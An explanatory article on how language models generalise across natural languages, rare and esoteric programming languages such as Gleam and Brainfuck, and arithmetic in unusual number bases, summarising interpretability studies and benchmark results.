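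Researchers studied Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, although that was still 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. In one test, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese after seeing four other words with their translations. No sensible word appeared in the first half of the model's layers. Then the English word "flower" became the most probable, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer.

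Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers work with concepts that don't belong to any one language, but that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because English dominates the training text. It also looks as if the model could be translating into English first. The two explanations are hard to distinguish with the logit lens, since it always displays the internal state as words.

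Changing a model's internal state is a better test than reading it. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published such a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as smallness or an opening quotation mark in French. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for "small", "opposite" and "large" were active in all three languages. Other features tracked the language of the question and helped select the right word.

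The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning. A model that handled each language separately would probably not respond this way to features taken from English.

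The overlap was partial. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three questions, but only 10 were among the important ones for all three answers. The researchers also had to turn the synonym features up to six times their normal strength. English had an advantage, because the features for "large" were connected more strongly to the English word than to its equivalents.

Researchers also compared which features were active on the same paragraphs in different languages. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference between the models was clearest for languages that don't share an alphabet.

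Is this sharing a result of training mostly on English? Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up anything from 20% to 90% of the text, and one model on no English at all. They gave each feature a score for how evenly it responds to the languages:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

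Here pₗ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language l. The score is zero for a feature that responds to only one language and highest for one that responds equally to all five. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle layers and lower again in the last layers. The pattern was the same for every mixture, including the one without English. Models with only 4 layers did not show it, so this sharing across languages may need a minimum depth.

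Shared features don't make a model equally good in every language. Harrasse and colleagues found that when a model succeeded in English but failed in another language, the features for that language were often weaker in the late layers. Arabic had a further disadvantage because the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, cut many Arabic words into small fragments that the early layers had to put back together.

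Some newer results cast some doubt on how much models share between languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models gave answers with different meanings to more than 55% of questions asked in both English and Swahili. In a third, smaller model, the predictions for the two languages gradually drifted apart over the layers, and the paper presents this as evidence of partly separate concepts. The drift is weak evidence compared with the differing answers, because it would also occur if the model were gradually choosing English and Swahili words for the same concept.

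The amount of sharing is also hard to measure. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, applied four common measures to 21 models and got conflicting results. They suggest that the vectors in many models crowd into a narrow region, which can make unrelated sentences look alike. After they accounted for differences such as model size, only one measure still tracked how well skills transferred between languages. The Anthropic experiments are less affected by this problem because they tested what the features do, not just how similar they look.

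### How the two explanations fit together

Incidental translations might themselves cause the shared representation, in which case the two explanations would be one. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested this with English and Finnish, two very different languages. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with translated sentences making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. All four ended up with similar amounts of sharing in the middle layers, though the translations may have helped it develop faster early in training. The ordinary web text might have contained unnoticed translations, so even the 0% model may have trained on some.

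Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, avoided most of this problem by using separate models, each trained on a single language. English made up at most 0.1% of the text for the other languages in their main analysis. Vectors from two models can't be compared directly, like maps drawn with north pointing in different directions, so they used a few thousand translated sentences to find one rotation that aligned the two sets. They could then match new sentences to their translations 89% of the time, but almost never without the rotation.

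They also took the English model's vector for a country, rotated it and put it into the German model while it was completing a sentence about the capital of a different country. This made the first country's capital more probable in 85% of cases, compared with about half for a random vector and 98% for a vector from the German model itself. The score counts any increase in probability, even if another answer remains more likely, although Zhou and colleagues describe the result as flipping the German model's prediction.

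These separate models must have learned similar structures because people write about much the same world in every language. But Zhou and colleagues still had to supply the rotation for the models to work together. A single model trained on several languages has to learn its own links between them.

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed this process in a model that they trained on nine languages without deliberately including translations. At first the model mostly copied. Asked for the French equivalent of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), it wrote "irréparable", which starts with the same letters but has the wrong meaning. After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that had no tokens in common with their translations. To see when the shared middle layers had developed, the researchers combined middle layers from earlier stages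 of training with the first and last layers of the final model. Middle layers from halfway through training already gave 90% of the final performance, so they had become useful before the rest of the model could make full use of them.

This helps explain why mixed documents matter so much for translation and so little for other tasks. Shao and colleagues checked how often the closest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation. Halfway through the layers, removing the mixed documents lowered this rate from 93.7% to 92.5% for whole sentences and from 68.7% to 55.1% for single words. The models still matched sentences by their general meaning but were worse at finding the exact word. That matters more in translation because a translator has to translate even the difficult words, while a reader can often follow an argument without knowing every word.

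Incidental translations therefore best explain why a model can translate accurately and answer in the requested language. Shared representation better explains why it can understand a question in French and use facts or reasoning that it learned mainly in English. Both explanations require the training data to include some text in the other language, as it did for GPT-2's French and almost certainly did for Google's Bengali.

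How the balance shifts in much larger models is less certain. Removing translation pairs hurt Briakou and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model less than their smaller one, and Anthropic found more sharing across languages in the larger of its two models. Large models may therefore depend less on finding ready-made translations, but none of these removal experiments tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

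## How well do models write code in languages they have rarely seen?

Models do very badly when they have to write a program in a single attempt in a programming language they have rarely seen. The strongest models do much better when they can run code and fix their mistakes. In some languages, they then solve almost every problem, often by writing a Python program that generates the code in that language.

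"Cross-lingual code generation" can mean writing code, in Python for example, from a request in a language such as Japanese or Hindi, which tests whether the model understands the task. It can also mean writing code in a rare programming language, which tests whether the model knows that language's grammar and commands, even if the request is in English. People's first coding requests to GPT-3 tested neither ability, since they mostly asked in English for Python or web page code.

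### Requests in languages other than English

Nearly all early code benchmarks had English prompts. *HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) presents the same problems in 23 natural languages and 12 programming languages. It has 22,080 prompts, or 80 for each pairing of a natural language with a programming language.

In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same programming problems in English, Japanese and Chinese to measure how much the language of the request affects the code they write. Most problems came from the programming contest websites AtCoder and LeetCode, and the rest came from BigCodeBench, where the model completes code from a specification. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

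The gap between the best and worst language was 3.6 to 6.6 percentage points for three open models and 2.7 to 15.6 points for a group that included GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The best language was not always English. Models usually did best in the languages in which a website officially publishes its problems, which are English and Japanese for AtCoder and English and Chinese for LeetCode. The models may have seen some of the official versions in training, which would raise their scores on those versions even if they were equally good at all three languages.

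The gap also depends on the model. On AtCoder's second-easiest level, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a fairly small open model, solved 76.2% of the problems in English but only 49.7% in Japanese. When Tokumasu and colleagues first ran the Japanese text through Google's translation tool, the model solved 75.7%, so its trouble was evidently with reading the problems rather than programming the solutions.

Translation had the opposite effect on a stronger model. On the next level, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about 79% of the problems in Japanese and 80% in English, but only 54.5% when given Google's English translation of the Japanese. The model could clearly read English, so the translation had probably lost or changed something important. A translation tool has more chances to make mistakes on AtCoder's problems because they are long and about three quarters of them have a story around the task, compared with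 a fifth of LeetCode's.

Japanese and Chinese have plenty of training text, so these gaps probably understate the difficulty for low-resource languages. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig et al., 2026) tested agents in ten languages, including Serbian, Czech and Hindi. Native speakers wrote the 300 tasks, and the best of six frontier models solved 63.1% of them. The tasks involve problems with no direct English equivalent, such as text encoding and local conventions, so there is no English score to compare this with.

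### Programming languages with almost no training data

Low-resource programming languages such as Lua and Racket have little public code compared with Python. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) studied no-resource languages, of which a model has seen almost nothing. Many of these are private languages that companies develop for their own use. Because outsiders can't easily test those, the researchers chose two new public languages, Gleam and MoonBit.

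Gleam had its first stable release in March 2024, and the MoonBit compiler came out that December. In July 2025 GitHub had about 2,900 Gleam projects and 400 MoonBit projects, compared with 22,200 for Racket and 21.5 million for Python. Before March 2024 it had only 560 Gleam projects and 7 MoonBit projects.

Giagnorio and colleagues translated three benchmarks into both languages. The first two were HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short and mostly easy problems. The third, McEval-Hard, has 227 tasks they selected from the hardest part of an existing benchmark. ChatGPT drafted the translations, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. They ran each model ten times on every task, giving it a function's description and first line. The table gives pass@1 on McEval-Hard for seven of the nine languages they tested.

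| Model | Python | Java | Lua | Haskell | Racket | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 53.8% | 32.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini | 88.9% | 86.4% | 69.1% | 84.0% | 52.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 70.6% | 72.6% | 62.1% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.0% | 64.7% | 54.5% | 27.0% | 28.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Scores ranged from 27% to 84% across all the low-resource languages, so models did not always do badly in languages with little training data. The models failed almost completely in Gleam and MoonBit.

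The models did somewhat better on the two easier benchmarks, scoring between about 5% and 20%, but some of those tasks required almost no knowledge of the language. One MoonBit task asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt already contains the function's first line, so the model only has to write code that multiplies the side length by itself twice, which looks the same in many languages.

Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, meaning the code broke the language's grammar and could not run. These made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as many as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam, compared with less than 10% of failures in most of the better-known languages. A program that can't run gives little evidence about whether the model had the right method, so these scores may understate how well the models understood the problems.

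All four models are old. The training data for GPT-4o and o3-mini ended in October 2023, before either language had a stable release. The study needed older models because a newer one might have learned Gleam from the web. The results therefore measure how well models handle a language they have hardly seen, but not how well current models write Gleam.

### Teaching a model a new programming language

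Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models Gleam and MoonBit. The method that took the fewest resources was to add either five similar pieces of code or relevant passages from the language's documentation to the prompt. This helped on easy tasks but not much on hard ones. With examples, GPT-4o's score on McEval-Hard rose from 1.0% to 1.2% in Gleam and from 0.9% to 8.1% in MoonBit. With documentation, it reached 2.2% in Gleam and 6.1% in MoonBit.

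Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned models on functions that came with a description, but these amounted to only 3.6 million tokens for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit. Further pretraining, in which the model goes back to predicting the next token, could use whole files of code and the official documentation. That gave 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit, each still less than a ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 trained on. The researchers removed files that overlapped with the benchmarks so that the models wouldn't learn the answers.

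After further pretraining, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 12.5% of McEval-Hard in Gleam and 25.9% in MoonBit. After fine-tuning, it had solved only 3.0% and 10.9%.

Further pretraining can make a model worse at following instructions, which is a problem for anyone who wants a coding assistant. The researchers therefore applied it to the base model, the version from before the developer trained it to follow instructions. The resulting model was better at Gleam but was still not an assistant. Repeating the developer's instruction training would be expensive, and the data for it is usually not public.

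They got around this with simple arithmetic on the models' parameters, which are also called weights:

new model = further-pretrained base + (instruction model − original base)

The three models on the right have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. The difference in brackets is the change that instruction training made to each weight. Adding it to the further-pretrained model takes almost no extra computation and produces a model that has learned Gleam and can follow instructions. The table shows the scores on McEval-Hard before and after this step.

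| Model | Language | Further pretraining only | With the weight difference added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Gleam | 12.5% | 26.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | MoonBit | 25.9% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Gleam | 4.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | MoonBit | 19.9% | 19.8% |

The larger model scored above 25% in both languages, while the smaller one did not in either. After training, the larger model was about as good in MoonBit as its ordinary version was in Racket, which has far more public code. It had probably learned most of what it needed from other programming languages and mainly lacked knowledge of MoonBit's grammar and commands. Syntax errors fell to less than a fifth of all failures after either kind of training, which fits this explanation. But the model still scored far below its 70.6% in Python, so knowing other languages did not fully make up for the missing practice.

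### What carries over from one programming language to another

Researchers had seen signs of this kind of transfer several years earlier. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, converted Python benchmarks into more than ten other programming languages. It reports that models could write some code in languages outside their training set, and that they could learn more from a few examples in the prompt. Even models trained on a single language could translate code between languages. Some of this ability may come from incidental data, as with GPT-2's French, because a Python file can contain pieces of code in other languages.

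Similarity between languages also seems to help. Lua has only about half as many GitHub projects as R, but the models Giagnorio and colleagues tested did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons. The researchers suggest this is because Lua is more like Python. The exception was o3-mini on McEval-Hard, which solved 80.1% of the problems in R and 69.1% in Lua.

Languages are harder to compare on larger pieces of software, because the tasks differ too. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) tested agents on 1,782 tasks from real software projects, and the best agent solved 36.2%. Agents generally did better in Python and Java than in Go and C++, which the paper attributes to the amount of training data. But C++ is not a rare language, and each language had its own projects and tasks, so the tasks in some languages may have been harder. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) now offers tasks of this kind in less common languages.

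### Languages that are hard on purpose

People invent esoteric programming languages as puzzles, jokes or experiments. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five of them to test whether models can apply what they know about programming to very unfamiliar languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid that the computer can move through in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

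All of these languages are much rarer than Python. Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub projects labelled with each language and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. The rarer languages also have almost no practical use, so AI companies have little reason to train models on them.

The benchmark has 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to well-known algorithms such as finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. The prompt included documentation for the language, and a program had to pass six tests. GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting (xhigh) and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved all 80 problems in Python.

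The best score in the esoteric languages was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 after up to five rounds in which it received the results of its program and could revise it. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four levels, and none solved anything in Whitespace. Extra attempts hardly helped. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the problems with one attempt and 3.8% with eight.

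Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier study of Pyth, a language based on Python, in which examples had raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. They think the models could apply their knowledge of Python to Pyth, but knew no language similar to the esoteric ones.

The models failed in different ways depending on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid but many did the wrong thing, for example because they were off by one position in memory. In Whitespace and Unlambda, most programs weren't valid. The models kept putting visible text into their Whitespace programs, even when the prompt told them to use only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

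Sharma and Chopra conclude that the models fail mainly because they have seen so little of these languages, but the experiment can't separate how rare a language is from how hard it is to write. Esoteric languages are awkward by design, and even a simple calculation can take a very long program. The researchers argue that difficulty alone can't be the reason, since AI systems have solved very hard mathematical problems. This is not very convincing, because a system can be good at difficult proofs and still be bad at keeping track of thousands of tiny steps. Sharma and Chopra accept that separating rarity from difficulty would take a controlled test, such as an invented language that some models see more of in training than others. The results for Gleam and MoonBit are better evidence that rarity matters, because both are ordinary languages designed for practical work.

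### Printing the letter A in Brainfuck

A small example shows why Brainfuck is awkward to write. A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255 and starting at 0. The program is always at one cell, and the language has eight commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | Move to the next cell |
| `<` | Move to the previous cell |
| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell |
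| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell |
| `.` | Print the character whose number is in the cell |
| `,` | Read one character of input into the cell |
| `[` | If the cell is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the cell is not 0, jump back to the matching `[` |

Computers store the letter A as the number 65. The simplest way to print it is to write 65 plus signs and a full stop. A loop makes the program shorter:

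```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

The first eight plus signs set the first cell to 8. Each pass of the loop adds 8 to the second cell and subtracts 1 from the first. The loop stops after eight passes, when the first cell is 0 and the second is 64. The program then moves to the second cell, adds 1 and prints an A. If the writer leaves out the last plus sign, it prints the character @ instead.

Another way is to write a short Python program that writes the Brainfuck:

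```
def show(text):
    code = ""
    for letter in text:
        code += "[-]" + "+" * ord(letter) + "."
    return code

print(show("A"))
```

In Python, `ord` gives a letter's number, and multiplying a plus sign by 65 gives 65 plus signs. The Brainfuck loop `[-]` subtracts 1 from the cell until it reaches 0. The generated program is longer than the hand-written one, but nobody has to count anything, and the same function works for any ordinary English text.

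This matters more when a program has to calculate. Brainfuck reads the digit 5 as its character code, 53, and a cell can't hold a number above 255. To add 100 and 200, a program has to work digit by digit and carry, as people do on paper. It also has to keep track of which cell holds which digit. A Python program can do this by naming the cells.

### Agents that write Python to produce Brainfuck

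Three months after EsoLang-Bench, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) published *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave six agents the same 80 problems in four of the benchmark's five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

Each agent worked through the problems in order, in a folder that kept its files for later problems. It could run programs as often as it liked and submit up to three answers per problem. After each submission, it saw how many of the six tests its program had passed, but not the tests themselves. The table compares GPT-5.4 xhigh in the two studies.

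| Language | One attempt, no tools | Up to five rounds of feedback | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The model was the same, so the improvement must come almost entirely from the way it worked. Seeing the results of its programs can't have been enough, because it also saw them in the feedback rounds of the first study. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers ran every agent two more times in each language and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two.

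In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. They tested the generated code and corrected the Python when something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. Nothing in the prompt suggested the strategy. The researchers discovered it by reading the logs of a test they had designed to measure how many problems each agent could solve.

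Claude Opus 4.6 switched from writing Brainfuck by hand to generating it with Python in the middle of a session. It wrote its first four programs by hand, and the fourth, a 1,884-character program to add two whole numbers, failed. It then wrote Python tools for choosing cells, copying numbers and doing decimal arithmetic. It used these tools to generate a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed every test, and kept using them for later problems.

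To test how much this strategy mattered, the researchers reran the two strongest agents and made them write the code directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, while Opus solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

The drop may overstate the importance of generators, because the researchers enforced the rule by removing the agents' general command-line access. This also stopped the agents from using small scripts for other purposes, such as checking their work. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the problems, about six times its best Brainfuck score in the first study, so having more chances to test and correct a program must have helped as well.

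To test whether the weaker agents had just failed to think of the strategy, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based mainly on what Opus had done. The advice was to generate Brainfuck from Python, with instructions for organising the cells and handling numbers. In a second test, they also gave the agents a small library of working Python code, but no solutions to any of the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems the agents solved.

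| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and code library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made little difference, so not knowing the strategy can't have been the main problem. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use good tools but apparently could not build them from a description. The library spared them much of the work, because it has ready-made parts for numbers and, according to the written advice, Brainfuck programs usually fail at reading and printing numbers. Sonnet's 64 with the library is therefore not the same achievement as Opus's 64, since Opus had to make its own tools. Haiku got almost nowhere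 even with the library.

When the researchers let agents run their programs more times, Opus improved, but Haiku stayed near zero however many runs it had.

Such large differences were hard to predict from the usual coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in well-known Python projects, all six scored between 73% and 80%, but their average scores in the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest average in those languages, was only about three points behind the best agent on SWE-bench Verified.

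### Did the agents generalise?

The agents' success shows that the models could apply what they knew about programming to an unfamiliar language, contrary to the simplest reading of EsoLang-Bench. GPT-5.4 wrote a working generator, which requires knowing exactly what each Brainfuck command does and how to build arithmetic out of those commands. It scored low in the first study mostly because long, fragile programs are hard to write without the right tools. If it is reasonable to test a model with access to a computer, GPT-5.4 already had a capability that the first tests didn't detect.

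Sharma and Chopra had set out to measure a slightly different kind of generalisation, however. When the agents had to write Brainfuck themselves, they still failed on more than half of the problems they found easy in Python. The agents' solution was to turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. A human programmer would probably do the same, and the result is just as useful to someone who needs a working program. But this approach requires the model to be very good at Python or another common language, and it doesn't make the model fluent in the new one.

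The task may also not have been entirely new to the models. Brainfuck is rare but well known among programmers, and people have written programs that generate it. The models may have seen some of these programs in training. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the training data of closed models, and they don't claim that the languages were entirely new to the models. A smaller concern is that the tests came from a dataset that was already public, so an agent with internet access could have looked them up. That is unlikely to explain the results, because in the logs, agents build generators and correct them step by step.

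The agents that succeeded in Brainfuck might still do poorly in a language like Gleam. Their prompt included a short reference card with all of Brainfuck's commands. Gleam has a much larger grammar and a standard library, and a Python program that generates Gleam code still has to get these right. But an agent could read the documentation and learn from the compiler's error messages, while Giagnorio and colleagues' models had to answer without running anything. Their score of about 1% on hard Gleam tasks may therefore underestimate what an agent can do, as GPT-5.4's first score of 2.5% did in Brainfuck.

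## Can models calculate in unusual number bases?

Language models can calculate in unusual number bases, but they make far more mistakes than in ordinary base 10. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base 10 but fewer than a quarter of them in base 9. Later models that reason at length can often calculate in base 7, though they may need several attempts.

All the known evidence comes from deliberate tests, and nobody seems to have documented an accidental discovery of this ability. The tests still bear on whether a model that does something nobody trained it to do has learned a general method or only patterns that happen to fit the task, which the accidental discoveries leave open. Arithmetic in an unusual base is a simpler test of this than a rare programming language, because only one rule of ordinary arithmetic changes.

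### Adding in base 9

In decimal notation, the value of a digit depends on its position. The 2 in 27 stands for two tens and the 7 for seven units. In base b, each position is worth b times as much as the one to its right, so a numeral with the digits dₖ … d₁d₀ has the value

dₖbᵏ + … + d₁b + d₀

Base b uses the digits 0 to b − 1, so base 9 has no digit 9, and base 11 needs an extra digit for ten, usually written A.

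In base 9, 27 plus 62 is 100. The units, 7 and 2, add up to nine, so the units digit is 0 and 1 carries. In the next column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 also add up to nine, which gives another 0 and a leading 1. Converting to decimal confirms this, because 27 in base 9 is 25, 62 is 56, and their sum is 81, or 9².

Someone who adds the numbers as if they were decimal gets 89, which isn't a base-9 number because it contains a 9. The right method is the one children learn at school, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. A model that adds column by column should need only that change, but one that mostly remembers the answers to decimal sums would have little it could use.

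### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this idea to test how far models' skills depend on familiar conditions. They created "counterfactual tasks" by taking tasks that models did well and changing one condition, while keeping the general method the same. A model that has learned the general method should do about as well on the changed task, so a large drop suggests that its skill is partly tied to the usual conditions.

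The new conditions only have to be less common than the usual ones. Base 9 appears in textbooks, and the researchers didn't try to find conditions that were missing from the training data.

Across 11 tasks, the models did consistently worse when the usual conditions were changed. One task was to write programs in a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. On the 53 HumanEval problems where this change makes the usual solution fail, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. In another task, GPT-4 had to say whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal. It was right 87.8% of the time in normal chess but only 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped places, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

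The arithmetic test used two-digit addition, which GPT-3 could already do almost perfectly in base 10. Four models attempted 1,000 sums in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. The prompt named the base but contained no worked examples.

For the unusual bases, the researchers left out every sum that has the same answer in base 10. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both base 9 and base 10 because no column reaches nine. About a quarter of two-digit sums in base 9 are like this, so including them would have given credit to models that ignored the base.

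A model might also fail because it misunderstood the instruction, even if it could do the sum. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked each model which number comes next after a given one. They used 200 numbers per base, half ending in the base's highest digit and half ending in 0. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30 and the number after 20 is 21. A model that ignored the base would be right only for the numbers ending in 0 and would score about 50%. The table shows GPT-4's results.

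| Base | Sums, answering directly | Sums, reasoning step by step | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually counted correctly in base 9, so misunderstanding the base can explain only a small part of its errors. The cause is harder to judge for GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, which all scored at least 98% in base 10 when answering directly but got no more than a third of the sums right in any other base. Claude scored only 47.5% on the comprehension check in base 9, about what it would get by ignoring the base.

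Familiarity seems to matter more than closeness to base 10. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Step-by-step reasoning helped in three of the unusual bases but made GPT-4 worse in base 8. Wu and colleagues suggest that in cases like this, a model may have memorised answers without being able to work them out, so spelling out the steps leads to more errors.

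The gap in accuracy between base 10 and bases 9 and 16 widened with longer numbers. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.2% for two-digit numbers to 83.4% for four-digit ones. In base 9 it fell from 38.6% to 14.6%, and in base 16 from 74.0% to 9.1%.

Worked examples narrowed it again. One example raised GPT-4's score on two-digit sums in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen raised it to 99.9%, the same as in base 10. In base 9, sixteen examples raised the score to 88.4%. (In bases 11 and 16, a single example made GPT-4 worse, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits, but further examples helped.)

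Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. They describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, and don't conclude that the models can only recite. Their results support this view. Adding in base 10 would have gotten every base-9 sum wrong, so GPT-4 must have been doing something else to get 23.4% of them right. It also couldn't have copied the answers to a thousand different sums from sixteen examples. It must have been able to apply the carrying rule to new numbers, even though it often failed to do so without examples.

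### Don't people find base 9 harder too?

Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, but that wouldn't mean they can't add. In reply, Wu and colleagues use a distinction from linguistics between competence (what someone is able to do) and performance (what they do on a given occasion). They suggest that people may do worse in an unfamiliar base when time is short, but not necessarily when they have plenty of time to think and correct themselves. They add that copying human behaviour need not be the goal of a language model.

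This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Wu and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and did not test any people. GPT-4 also had no chance to check and revise its work, so by the same reasoning its scores could understate its competence. They accept that this is arguable, but answer that worked examples can be seen as giving the model more room to work, and that a sizeable gap remained. In base 9, the gap was still 11.5 percentage points after sixteen examples.

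The bases may also differ in difficulty. Base 11 has one more digit symbol than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average because numbers take up more digits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both points, but neither seems large enough to explain a fall from 100% to 23.4% on two-digit sums.

### A decimal shortcut for base 8

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) looked inside a model to find out how it reached its answers, which a score doesn't show. It started with an even simpler task, off-by-one addition. The prompt gives examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then ends with "3 + 3 =". A model that picks up the pattern answers 7. This task is probably very rare in training text, but all six models in the study could do it to some extent and improved with more examples.

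The researchers studied Gemma-2 9B, a fairly small Google model. They focused on its attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They ran the model on one prompt with ordinary sums and another with off-by-one sums, then copied the activity of selected heads from the first run into the second. If the answer to 3 + 3 moved from 7 back towards 6, those heads had helped add the extra 1.

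Ye and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence, a mechanism they call function induction. In each example, the first group detects that the answer differs from the expected one. At the final equals sign, the second group retrieves this difference and shifts the new answer by the same amount. The third group, near the end of the network, seems to combine the possible answers into a final output. Function induction resembles a known mechanism that lets a model repeat text. When a word reappears, the model predicts the word that followed it earlier. In function induction, the model reuses an operation instead of a word.

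To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the output of six heads in the second group with their output from ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six randomly chosen heads made little difference. When the researchers added the second group's output to a prompt in which the model only had to repeat a number, the model favoured the next number up. Each head had a different effect. For example, one made the next number more likely, while another made the original number less likely.

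The account is incomplete, since the heads the researchers first identified reproduced about 78% of the effect. But the researchers found similar heads in three other models, so this is unlikely to be a quirk of Gemma.

The same six heads also help with other tasks, including a simple letter-shifting cipher and base-8 addition. They can help in base 8 because its answers often differ from the decimal ones by a fixed amount. When the units column reaches eight, the base-8 answer uses up eight units to make the carried 1, whereas a carried 1 in decimal stands for ten. The base-8 answer therefore looks like the decimal answer plus 2. For example, 25 + 16 is 41 in decimal and 43 in base 8. A model can get the right answer by adding in decimal and then adding 2, as long as it does this only when the units column carries. (If the next column carried too, the answer would need another 20, but Ye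 and colleagues used only sums with two-digit answers.)

Gemma was bad at deciding when to make the adjustment. The researchers gave it 100 sums of each kind, each after 32 examples.

| Units digits add up to | Example | Decimal answer | Base-8 answer | Sums where Gemma treated both digits as it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16 |
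| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14 |

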